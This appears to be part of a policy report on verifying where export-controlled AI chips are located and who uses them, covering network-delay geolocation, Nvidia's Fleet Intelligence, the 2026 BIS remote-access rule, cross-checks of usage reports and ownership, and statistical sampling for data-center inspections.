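The figures for fiber are less safe than those for light speed, though they look more useful. Radio and laser links carry signals at close to the full speed of light, so an operator with such a link could place a chip 50% farther away than the fiber figure allows and still reply in time. A cautious licensor would use the light-speed column.

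Suppose an operator has an approved site in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and the licensor has a timing server in Singapore. A chip at the site replies in 10 ms, so it is within 1,500 km of the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 25 ms even at light speed. The licensor can therefore be confident that the chip is not in Shanghai or anywhere else in mainland China.

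Knowing that a chip is within 1,500 km of a server in Singapore isn't enough to be confident that the chip is in Malaysia, because that circle also contains Singapore, much of western Indonesia, and parts of Thailand and Vietnam. Adding servers helps, because the chip must be inside every server's circle. But if Johor and Singapore are 30 km apart, their round-trip times differ by only 0.2 ms, which ordinary variation in network equipment would hide.

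The method is weakest near borders. Hanoi, for example, is less than 150 km from China. Even with a server in Hanoi, the licensor could rule out that the chip is in China only if the reply arrived in under a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to produce its signature. Every extra millisecond of processing adds 150 km to the radius of the circle.

Delays in real networks also make chips look farther away than they are, even when nobody is cheating. Suppose a chip is 500 km from the server, but the cable between them follows a 750 km route. The signal needs 7.5 ms for the round trip, and if routers and the chip itself add 3 ms, the licensor measures 10.5 ms. In that time, a signal moving at light speed could reach a chip 1,575 km away and return, so the chip could be about three times as far away as it really is. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply removes some of the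 delay from congestion, but doesn't correct for an indirect cable route.

A slow reply can make a location check inconclusive. If the chip in Johor took 40 ms to reply because its traffic went through a distant exchange, the circle of its possible locations would include most of China. A chip in Shanghai with a good fiber connection could reply in about the same time, so the licensor could not tell which city the chip was in, even though the operator had done nothing wrong. The usual remedy is to add a timing server nearer the site, so a licensor with few servers would get many inconclusive results in countries far from them. The licensor would also have to be sure where its own servers were.

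A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is near, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away, because an operator can always add delay. The method can confirm that an honest operator's chips are where they should be, but it can't prove smuggling, since a smuggler's chips would reply slowly or not at all. It is therefore useful only if the operator has to produce a fast reply or offer other evidence, such as an inspection.

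A fast reply is evidence of a chip's location only if the timed message requires the chip's own signature and the signing key is still inside the chip. Without the signature requirement, an operator could move the chips and leave a cheap computer at the approved site to answer for them. If the key had been extracted, that computer could sign the replies too.

Timing cannot establish several facts that a renewal depends on. It can't identify the building, because even a 1 ms reply could come from any data center within 150 km. A licensor could put a timing device inside the approved building, but an operator willing to move the chips could move the device with them, unless an inspector had fixed it in place or outside servers were also timing it. Timing also can't show who owns the chip, since a sale doesn't change the signal.

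A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it remotely. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that knowing a chip's position is not enough because a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without importing anything. The US restrictions on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026 address this, and a licensor would have to check compliance through operators' declarations and customer records.

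Wccftech reports that Nvidia has built and privately demonstrated a version of location verification that indicates which country a chip is operating in. That level of precision is physically possible in most places, but a private demonstration is weak evidence of accuracy. A licensor would want a trial with chips at known addresses that measured how often the method confirms chips that are where they should be, and how often it wrongly confirms chips deliberately placed across a border. The trial would have to include sites with poor connections, because testing only between well-connected cities would overstate the method's accuracy.

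### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does

Fleet Intelligence is the closest system in use to the register and checks a licensor would need. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as optional software to help data centers keep their chips running, and made it generally available for free in May 2026.

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to its published code (Nvidia, 2026), the agent monitors the chips' power use, temperature, clock speed, utilization, memory and error messages, as well as the server's processor, disks, network and drivers. It sends these readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, but it can't change the machine's settings. The service also checks the signed measurements of supported chips every day, or whenever the customer asks.

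The customer's dashboard groups machines by location into "compute zones", each of which corresponds to a physical or cloud site. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* explains that a newly enrolled machine appears as "Unassigned", and the customer then puts it in a group. A licensor that copied the zone into the register would therefore be recording where the customer says the machine is, without a measurement to confirm it.

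Nvidia can also estimate location independently, by combining readings from the chips with measurements of network delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Delay measured with ordinary software on the server has the weakness described above, that the server and the chips might be in different places. The agent's code is also public, which helps customers see what Nvidia collects, but the operator controls the server and could use the code to write an agent that sends false readings. The signed measurements are much harder to fake because signing them requires the key inside the chip.

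Accounts differ on how much Nvidia itself sees. Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia can see when its chips appear in places where they aren't permitted. Tom's Hardware reports that the company does not automatically receive location data from every customer. Both could be true if the data pass through Nvidia's servers but some customers choose not to share their location. In its original announcement, Nvidia described the data as "customer managed and customizable". A regulator could not accept that arrangement, because the operators it was checking would decide what data it received.

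On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, unlike general cloud companies such as Amazon. Nvidia described the software as a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by BIS, so the customer produces the evidence and BIS examines it. Some coverage, including TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, instead described Nvidia as doing the verifying during BIS inspections.

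The announcement left out much of what a licensor would need to know. TecnoAndroid points out that Nvidia gave neither a timetable nor an exact method for checking location, and TechRadar that it disclosed no penalties for companies that fail to comply. Nvidia does have some leverage, though. Before the announcement, Tom's Hardware relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that cloud companies in Southeast Asia already had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. That gives growing companies a reason to cooperate, but a company that has already bought all the chips it wants, or that buys through intermediaries, has less to lose.

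Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips in the field. This is about 1% of Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's total shipments by the end of 2025, or 2% of the example fleet, equal to 40 average sites. It is enough to show the software works outside a laboratory. But most of these chips probably belong to customers who volunteered, which smugglers would not have done. Coverage among reluctant companies will be a better test, which the new requirement may provide.

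Fleet Intelligence can't enforce anything on the chips it monitors. Nvidia told Reuters that its chips have no feature that lets the company or anyone else disable them remotely (TweakTown, *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*). So if a monitored chip turned up in a prohibited country, Nvidia could tell BIS and refuse to sell the customer more chips, but the chip would keep working. An operating license would need the firmware changes Petrie describes, which Nvidia has not said it will make.

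### Whether the industry can do it

Chip companies have disputed that even tracking chips is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, however, says Nvidia's representatives worked with him on the technical questions and told him, as he remembers it, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes the MIT Technology Review interview in which he said this. The representatives never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

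Both sides have a stake in the bill. Foster wants it to pass, and the association's members would have to pay for compliance and might lose sales. Without a written record, Foster's account of the conversation would prove little on its own, but Nvidia's later conduct supports part of it. Two months after the association's objection, Nvidia released a service that checks chips' identities every day, and by the end of November it was making the service compulsory for some customers. It would probably not have done this if it considered the technology infeasible.

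The disagreement is also partly about what "feasible" means. The bill would also accept audits or a company's certification, so Nvidia could comply without using network delay to locate chips. Tracking a cooperative customer's newest chips is also much easier than tracking older chips whose operator is trying to hide them. Ansari distinguishes commercial evaders from well-resourced groups and national governments, and argues for hardware that reveals tampering because expecting hardware to resist every attack is unrealistic. If the standard is revealing tampering, checking the identity of recent Nvidia chips is feasible now. The association's description of the technology as "untested" is still fair for checking location, at least until someone publishes how accurate the method is against operators who try to defeat it.

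Chip companies may come to see advantages in location checks. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could let the companies keep selling to countries that governments might otherwise bring under export controls, because customers there could show cheaply that they still had their chips. A company facing a ban on sales to a whole region might prefer to install the location-checking software.

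Foster wants to go further than the Chip Security Act. He told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a license to operate advanced GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes, and a check before a chip could connect. Nvidia's private assurance, if he remembers it correctly, covered tracking chips but not stopping them.

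## Checking usage reports and end-user declarations

Because a location check can't show what a chip is doing or who is using it, a licensor would depend on the usage report and end-user declaration that the operator submits before each renewal. An operator could falsify either one, so most of the checking consists of comparing them with records that the operator doesn't control.

### What a usage report could contain

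The published designs don't specify a form for the report. The simplest version would contain only the clock-cycle count that Petrie's meter already keeps. A more detailed report would answer more of the licensor's questions but also reveal more about the operator's business.

| Detail in the report | What the licensor learns | What a competitor could learn from a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | How long each chip ran | How much of the fleet is switched on |
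| Utilization | How much of that time the chip was busy | Whether a cloud company is short of customers or short of chips |
| Cluster size | The most chips that worked together on one job, and for how long | When an AI company is training a new model, and roughly how large the effort is |
| Customer totals | How many chips each major customer used, and for how many hours | Who the customers are and how fast each is growing |

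Utilization shows that a chip was busy but not whether the work was "finished, repeated, or thrown away", according to the chief executive of WEKA, a data storage company, in WEKA's *New Research Challenges GPU Utilization as Measure of Inference Infrastructure* (2026). WEKA was promoting its own way of measuring performance, but the point is sound. A licensor couldn't use utilization to work out the size of the model somebody trained.

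A licensor concerned only with diversion could leave out cluster size, which matters mainly for rules about large training runs. It would need customer totals, but only for large customers. If operators named only customers that had more than 100 chips at once, an average site in the example fleet, with 2,500 chips, could have at most 24 such customers at a time. Operators would have to count a parent company's accounts together, or a large customer could avoid the list by opening several small accounts.

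### Testing a report against other records

The licensor knows how many cycles it allowed each chip. For a chip running at 2 GHz, a 90-day allowance is about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> cycles. If the chip's counter, read through attestation, shows that it used only 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup>, the chip ran for about 69 days and was off for the other 21. A reported repair could explain the gap, but if the operator reported that the chip ran all quarter, the licensor should ask where it was, because three weeks is long enough to ship a server abroad.

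The arithmetic is the easiest part of a usage report to check. A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour, so 2,500 chips provide 5.4 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. Customers' hours, the operator's own use, idle time and downtime must add up to that total. Software can send back a report that doesn't add up before an official reviews it. But a dishonest operator can make the total match by listing a hidden customer's hours as idle.

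Electricity is harder to disguise, since the power company has its own meter. Suppose the operator of an average site reports that its chips were switched on all quarter but busy only 40% of the time. Assume that a busy chip accounts for 1.4 kW and an idle one for 0.5 kW, including a share of the server and the cooling. The site should then have used:

- 2.16 million busy chip-hours × 1.4 kW = 3,024 MWh
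- 3.24 million idle chip-hours × 0.5 kW = 1,620 MWh
- total = 4,644 MWh

The power company's bill shows 6,200 MWh, about a third more. Spread over the quarter, the difference equals a constant load of about 720 kW.

The extra 720 kW might have an innocent source, such as ordinary web servers that the operator has installed in another room on the same meter. But it could also mean that the operator ran 800 of the supposedly idle chips all quarter for a customer it didn't report, since each chip draws 0.9 kW more when busy than when idle.

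The cycle count may not show how much work the chips did, because a chip's clock can keep running while the chip is idle. The licensor could ask for readings from a meter that serves only the AI chips, and for the purchase records of the web servers. Utilization counters would also show how much the chips were used, if the chips signed them.

This test works better at small sites than at large ones. If the licensor's estimate of electricity use is wrong by 10%, the error at the average site is about 464 MWh, which equals the extra electricity 240 idle chips would use if they were busy for the whole quarter. At a site with 50,000 chips, the same percentage error could hide the activity of nearly 4,800 chips. A licensor would need separate meters and better estimates for the largest data centers, where a hidden customer could use the most chips.

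Governments may begin to collect some of these figures independently. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If Malaysia shared those disclosures, a licensor could compare them with operators' reports.

### What an end-user declaration should state

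| Field | What the operator states | What the licensor can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Legal name and registration number of the company that holds title | Sales records and the company register |
| Ultimate parent | The company at the top of the ownership chain, and where it has its headquarters | Shareholder registers and audited accounts |
| Operator | The company that runs the machines and controls who can log in | The lease and the electricity contract |
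| Major customers | Each one's name, ultimate parent, largest number of chips at once and total chip-hours | The usage report, contracts and invoices |
| Purpose | The kind of work, and whether a customer is doing it for somebody else | Contracts, and cluster size if the operator reports it |

Purpose is the hardest field to check, because a chip that recommends products to shoppers can use as many clock cycles as one that trains a military model.

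The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, contained something similar. Buyers in certain transactions would have had to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside a group of 18 approved destinations. The certification also covered renting out access to the chips, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. For shipments equal to about 16,000 H100s or more, BIS was to receive the certification before the first export.

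Such a certificate is only a promise. A declaration at renewal would also describe the quarter that just ended, so the licensor could compare it with the usage report and invoices. It is also easier to prove that a statement about the past is false than to prove that a signer never meant to keep a promise.

### Screening names and tracing owners

The usual first step is to compare every name in the declaration with government lists of restricted parties, such as BIS's Entity List. The software has to accept near matches, because companies abbreviate their names and one Chinese name can have several English spellings. Accepting near matches inevitably produces some false matches.

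Suppose the 400 operators in the example fleet declare 50 major customers each, or 20,000 names in all. Suppose also that ten of those customers are on a list, and that the software finds nine of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Officials would receive 409 alerts, and only about one in 45 would be right. They could dismiss most of the false alerts quickly by comparing addresses and registration numbers. If the licensor kept a record of companies it had cleared, and a tenth of the customers were new the next quarter, false alerts would fall from 400 to about 40.

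Name matching misses unlisted companies that are owned by listed ones. BIS tried to cover them in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule. As Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) explains, the rule extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by one or more listed companies. Before that, they applied only to companies BIS had named. BIS suspended the rule that November for a year, as part of trade negotiations with China. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Federal Inmate Loses Export Privileges From Prison Cell*, which summarizes a later notice.

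The 50% test counts indirect and combined ownership, so a licensor using it would have to calculate the total stake held by listed companies. If one listed company owns 30% of an operator and another owns 25%, the total is 55% and the restrictions apply. Suppose instead that a listed company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the operator. Under the US Treasury's version of the test, on which BIS modeled its own, the holding company is restricted because it is more than half owned, and its whole 50% stake in the operator counts. The operator is therefore restricted too, even though multiplying the two percentages gives only 30%.

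AI chips are subject to a different test, based on headquarters, which remains in force. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a license to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever that company is located. An exporter would need one to ship to a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company, even if neither company was on a list.

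Finding the ultimate parent can be slow. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace ownership to the people who ultimately benefit from it, but some countries don't publish shareholder records. K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) points out that companies in China and Southeast Asia often own shares in one another. These cross-shareholdings can obscure the ultimate parent. A licensor should do this research once for each company, then ask every quarter whether anything has changed.

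### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The closest existing model for these checks is the BIS rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centers in Southeast Asia had grown by renting the best American AI chips to Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license when a supplier has "knowledge" that advanced chips are going to a data center that will give certain companies "a significant volume of computing power". These are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or Country Group D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The data center can be anywhere, and the companies' access can be direct or through an intermediary.

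The threshold is more than 12 million "aggregate total processing performance", or TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It applies to one data center or to several linked ones that share work. The measure, which Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) traces to a technical note in the US control list, works like this for one chip:

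TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. Bit length is the number of bits used to represent each number the chip is working on, and the chip's official score is the highest result at any bit length.

Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already counts multiplications and additions separately, so the chip's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The score is the same at 8 bits, because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The aggregate is the sum of all the chips' scores, so it takes about 760 H100s to reach the threshold of 12 million. TechCrunch's estimate, which The Vanguard USA repeats, is about 750 H100s or H200s. About 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s would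 be enough.

If all the chips at an average site in the example fleet were H100s, one Chinese customer with 30% of the capacity would be at the threshold. The 800 hidden chips in the electricity example would be over it.

TPP measures how fast chips can work at one moment and does not account for how long a customer has them. A company that rented 700 H100s for a year would stay under 12 million TPP, while one that rented 800 for an afternoon would appear to exceed it, despite getting far less computing. A quarterly average would not reveal that brief peak, so a usage report needs to show each customer's peak as well as its total.

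It is also unclear whether to add together the computing power of unrelated Chinese customers. The preamble to the rule refers in different places to computing power for "an entity" and for "companies". If two such customers have 500 H100s each, neither is over the threshold, but together they are. A licensor would have to settle this before writing the software.

#### Customer checks

Besides finding out about a data center itself, suppliers must obtain information about its "know your customer" checks, including whether people or companies in the restricted countries own or control any of its customers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The firm also reads the rule as covering control without majority ownership, such as by a Chinese investor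 who holds 40% of the shares and can appoint most of the board.

The checks extend to customers' customers. They would cover, for example, a Japanese company that rents chips in Malaysia to train a model for a Chinese company. BIS had already called this kind of work a warning sign in May 2025, but only where the model might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes.

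A licensor could adopt the presumption directly by declining to renew when an operator won't identify its major customers. But it would need a different procedure for handling the answers, because with quarterly renewal it would have to read them from all 400 operators four times a year. Under the BIS rule, suppliers collect most of this information and keep it in their own files.

#### Monthly reports

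The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if somebody files monthly reports, but law firms disagree about who must file them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts the duty on the exempt recipients, whereas Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it on whoever exports or transfers the chips.

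The reports' contents fit Morrison Foerster's reading better. According to National Law Review, each report lists the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Most of this is already on a seller's invoice. The reports would help a licensor fill in its register of chips, but they are not usage reports, because they cover only the delivery.

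#### The 90-day deadline

Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license to continue. At BIS's 2025 average of 62 days per application, a data center would have to apply by 17 December. But most of the exporters who gave CSIS a figure reported average waits of more than 180 days. At that pace, even an application filed on the first day would be decided well after the deadline.

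Data centers that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", according to BIS, but the chips they already have keep working. If those chips needed operating licenses, missing the deadline would also stop them from working.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations. The agency had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. A licensor that planned to refuse renewals because of a data center's customers would want that authority written into a statute.

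### How a chip that hasn't moved can fall out of compliance

Under the remote-access rule, a data center may need a license for chips that have been in the same rack for two years. If it starts providing a significant volume of computing power to a restricted company, whoever is making the transfer, such as the owner or operator, must get permission from BIS.

Suppose a site in Johor has 2,500 H100s and rents 1,000 of them to a Japanese company. In the second week of the quarter, a Chinese company buys the Japanese one. The customer's name, contract and employees stay the same, and every chip still gives a fast, correctly signed reply. But the data center now provides about 15.8 million TPP to a company with a Chinese parent.

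The same thing could happen without a takeover. A Chinese customer with 700 chips might rent another 100, or an approved customer might accept a contract to train a model for a Chinese company. The data center's operator might not learn of such a contract unless its own agreement required the customer to disclose it.

A small site could break the rules without reaching the new threshold of 12 million TPP. BIS maintains that if a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power, the chips there are "for" that company and have needed a license since 2023. Holland & Knight notes that BIS wants companies that read the older rule more narrowly to report themselves. If a data center with 400 H100s rents 250 to one Chinese customer, those 250 chips come to about a third of the new threshold but more than half of the site's computing power. The declaration should therefore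 give each customer's share of the site's computing power as well as the number of chips the customer uses.

If operators reported changes only at renewal, the licensor would learn of them about 45 days late on average, and up to three months late. It could instead require notice within a few days when a major customer changes its parent company or exceeds a set number of chips. This would add to the licensor's work between renewals, but most customers won't change owners in a given quarter.

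### What paperwork can miss

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. The indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and claimed to be their user, while the defendants arranged for many of them to go on to China. It also alleges that the defendants set out dummy servers for inspectors to find. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which said that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating.

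If the allegations are true, screening the buyer's name would have achieved little, and the documents would have matched because the people preparing them were working together. Operating licenses would be more effective against this kind of scheme. A dummy server can't sign a reply, and the real chips in China would have stopped working when their first licenses ran out, unless somebody could make them appear to be at the approved site.

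US officials have investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that was once part of a Chinese gaming business, helped Chinese companies evade the chip controls. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA, the US government has wanted to put Megaspeed on a restricted list. Megaspeed has said that it complies with the law. Nvidia has said that it visited the company's sites and found no sign of diversion, and that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders.

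Nvidia's account could be correct and still not show who was using the chips. Visits and signed replies can show that chips are present, and a shareholder list can show who owns the company, but a Chinese customer could still be renting most of the computing power or have paid for the chips in advance. A licensor would need customer contracts, invoices and bank records to find that out. It should also ask who financed the purchase, particularly when a young company buys more chips than its revenue could pay for.

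## Inspecting data centers

Reports, declarations and signed replies reach a licensor through people or equipment that the operator controls. An inspector inside the data center can look for problems the operator might have hidden, such as a chip that doesn't match its ID, signs of tampering, or fewer chips than the register lists.

### What an inspector can establish

A signed reply proves that something used the right key, but not that the key is still inside the chip. To test this, an inspector could disconnect a server from the network, plug in a laptop and send each chip a new random number. If the replies stop once the server is disconnected, another machine has been answering for the chips. A small computer hidden inside the case could pass this test, so the inspector would also have to open some servers.

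Opening a server can also reveal tampering. Petrie warns that an attacker might interfere with signal wires so that a chip's meter misses some of its usage. Software may not detect an added wire, because the wire doesn't change the firmware.

The inspector can also establish how many chips the data center holds. A chip that has stopped responding may turn out to be broken and in a storeroom. The count might also reveal unregistered chips. If these still have their old firmware, they can run without a license, so the licensor would never learn of them from its own records.

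A single visit doesn't always resolve a suspicion. In September 2024, US officials visited the Malaysian data center of a Megaspeed subsidiary and found some of the chips still in boxes. They suspected the chips might go on to China but had no firm evidence, according to UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, which summarizes reporting by the New York Times. An inspector with a register could have recorded the ID of each boxed chip and asked for signed, timed replies a month later.

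### How a visit would go

The licensor first has to choose which sites to visit. Suppose it can make 400 visits a year to the 2,000 sites in the example fleet. It might spend half of them on sites where something already looks wrong, such as an electricity bill that doesn't match the usage report, and choose the other 200 sites at random. A site whose records raised no suspicion would then have a 10% chance of a visit each year, or 27% over three years. That may not deter a smuggler who expects to finish within months. But random visits would show the licensor how common violations are across the fleet, which it couldn't learn by visiting only suspicious sites.

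Next, the licensor must decide how much notice to give. An operator with two weeks' warning could retrieve missing servers or finish installing dummies. It would have to bring back the missing chips themselves, because chips from another of its sites would reply with the wrong IDs. That is hard to do within 24 hours if the missing chips are in another country. The licensor should also freeze the site's entries in the register when it gives notice, so that the operator can't use those hours to report the missing chips as sent away for repair.

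Inspectors need the operator's permission to enter, and a licensor could make that permission a condition of every license. BIS did something similar with its Data Center Validated End-User authorization, a form of advance approval created in 2024, which required applicants to agree to on-site reviews by US officials. The November 2026 rule on remote access abolished that authorization, as Holland & Knight explains. Operators that rent space in somebody else's building, and customers who keep their servers in locked cages, would also need leases that let inspectors in.

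On arrival, the inspector uses their own computer to draw a random sample of IDs from the register, and the operator shows them where to find each one. The inspector reads the label on the server, challenges the chips inside it and opens the case if the plan calls for it. A chip often sits under a heat sink, so reading the number on the chip itself may mean moving a customer's work elsewhere and switching the server off.

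Each ID then either matches the register, turns up in a different rack, or is missing. A chip in the wrong rack usually reflects a record-keeping error. If a chip is missing, the inspector should give the operator a chance to produce it or a repair receipt before leaving, because even an honest operator may have a few recent replacements that aren't in the register yet.

The inspector's report should list the sampled IDs, the discrepancies and the operator's explanation for each. It should also record the random number that produced the sample, so a reviewer can repeat the draw and confirm nobody chose the chips by hand.

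### How many chips to check

An inspector can be fairly sure of noticing a large gap by examining a random sample of the 2,500 chips at an average site. Suppose 25 of them, or 1%, are missing. The chance that the first chip drawn is present is 2,475 out of 2,500. If it is, the chance for the second is 2,474 out of 2,499, and so on. Multiplying the first 281 of these fractions gives the chance that all 281 chips are present, which is just under 0.05. A sample of 281 therefore has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip.

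A close approximation gives the sample size directly:

sample size ≈ (1 − 0.05<sup>1/D</sup>) × (N − (D − 1)/2)

N is the number of registered chips and D is the number missing. The 0.05 is the risk of finding none, and an inspector who wanted 99% confidence would replace it with 0.01. For the average site, the formula gives:

| Share missing | Chips missing | Sample for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
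|---|---|---|
| 10% | 250 | 29 |
| 5% | 125 | 58 |
| 1% | 25 | 281 |
| 0.2% | 5 | 1,126 |
| 0.04% | 1 | 2,375 |

Sampling detects large losses well but often misses small ones. If all 281 sampled chips are present, the inspector can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the site's chips are missing, but 10 or 15 could still be gone. If even one sampled chip is missing without a good explanation, the sensible next step is to count every chip at the site.

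The sample size an inspector needs depends mostly on the share of chips missing, not on the size of the site. At a data center with 50,000 chips, a sample of 298 is enough to detect a 1% loss, which is 500 chips. To have the same chance of detecting 25 missing chips there, the inspector would need to check about 5,650.

#### Why the draw must be random

The formula works only if every registered chip has the same chance of selection. If 125 chips are missing and the operator decides which racks to show, it can easily fill a sample of 58 from the 2,375 chips that remain. An operator that learns the sample the day before can make sure those 58 chips are in place.

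The inspector also has to draw the sample from the register, because a sample of the servers in the room can't include missing ones. Checking some servers in the room against the register is still useful, since it can turn up unregistered chips.

Another mistake would be to sample whole servers instead of individual chips. If each server holds eight chips, an average site has about 312 servers. An inspector might save time by checking every chip in 36 of them, for a total of 288 chips, which is more than the 281 in the table. But an operator that diverted chips would probably remove whole servers. If three servers (24 chips) were gone, the inspector would have only a 31% chance of choosing at least one of them.

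Sampling 281 individual chips avoids this problem, but the chips would be spread over about 190 servers, or 60% of the site. The visit would be very disruptive if the inspector had to switch off each one. At a site this small, it would be easier to count all 312 servers, challenge every chip through a direct connection, and open only a small random sample to look for tampering. The same formula gives the size of that sample, with D as the number of altered chips. This size is enough only if the inspector recognizes tampering every time. An inspector who noticed only half of the altered chips would need a sample about twice as large.

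### How the workload compares with BIS's

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) visits foreign buyers to conduct what it calls end-use checks. In fiscal 2025, it completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, covering every kind of good it controls. It made 54 before shipment, to decide whether a buyer was reliable, and 1,786 afterward, to confirm that goods had arrived and stayed where they should. Inspecting each site in the example fleet once a year would require 2,000 visits, about 9% more than the whole BIS program completed. Quarterly inspections would require 8,000, more than four times the program's total.

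BIS's export control officers, who work at US embassies and consulates, carried out about 88% of the checks. BIS had 12 of these officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). That works out to about 135 checks per officer a year, or two to three a week. A visit to confirm that one machine is in a factory can be short, but checking 2,500 chips would probably take at least a day.

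The overseas staff has grown since then. In July 2026, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the agency wanted to go from 25 enforcement officials abroad to 65. He described enforcement resources as "spread too thin" and argued that the enforcement unit should be orders of magnitude larger (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). His 25 may include people other than export control officers, so the number of officers may not have doubled in a year. If 65 officers each made 135 checks a year, they would make about 8,800 in total. That would cover quarterly visits to the example fleet, but only if inspecting a data center took no longer than today's average check and the officers stopped checking everything else.

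Kessler doesn't break the total down by region, so his testimony doesn't show how many officials cover Southeast Asia. Officers often cover several countries each, and dozens of countries have no officer, according to a bill described in Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025). BIS sometimes flies agents from the United States to countries without an officer. In September 2024, its top enforcement official gave South America as an example and said agents had traveled to Brazil (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Brazil has since become one of the five higher-risk countries in the remote-access rule. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) would create a program to station officers in every region, where their duties would include end-use checks.

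Some enforcement veterans would rather fund more visits than new chip features. In Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025), former senior BIS agent Dunlap predicts that on-chip tracking would produce many false positives, each of which BIS would have to investigate. He prefers paperwork, end-use checks and tracing chips through the supply chain. If 1% of the 2,000 example sites had a false alarm each quarter that the licensor could not resolve remotely, it would need 80 extra visits a year. But without remote checks, the licensor would have little information for choosing which sites to visit, and would have to visit many more to find the same number of violations.

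### When a government or company won't allow a check

US officials have no right to enter a building in another country, so an inspection abroad needs the host government's consent as well as the operator's. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November 2026 that his government could help the US check companies in Singapore, although it doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He also said that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. In 2025, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but used only 1% of the chips. Its consent would therefore give inspectors access to few of the chips that its companies buy. To inspect the rest, they would need consent from Malaysia and other countries where the data centers are.

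If BIS can't complete a check for reasons outside the US government's control, such as a buyer that officials can't find or a host government that won't arrange the visit, it can put the buyer on its Unverified List. Exporters can then no longer use license exceptions to ship goods to that company. Before shipping goods that don't need a license, they must get a signed statement from the company about how it will use them. Being on the list isn't a finding of guilt, and BIS removes companies once it has verified them.

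Under a policy it announced in October 2022, BIS could add a company to the Unverified List if the company's government prevented a check for 60 days. After 60 more days, BIS could move the company to the Entity List, which has much tighter restrictions. Being on either list makes it harder for the company to buy more chips.

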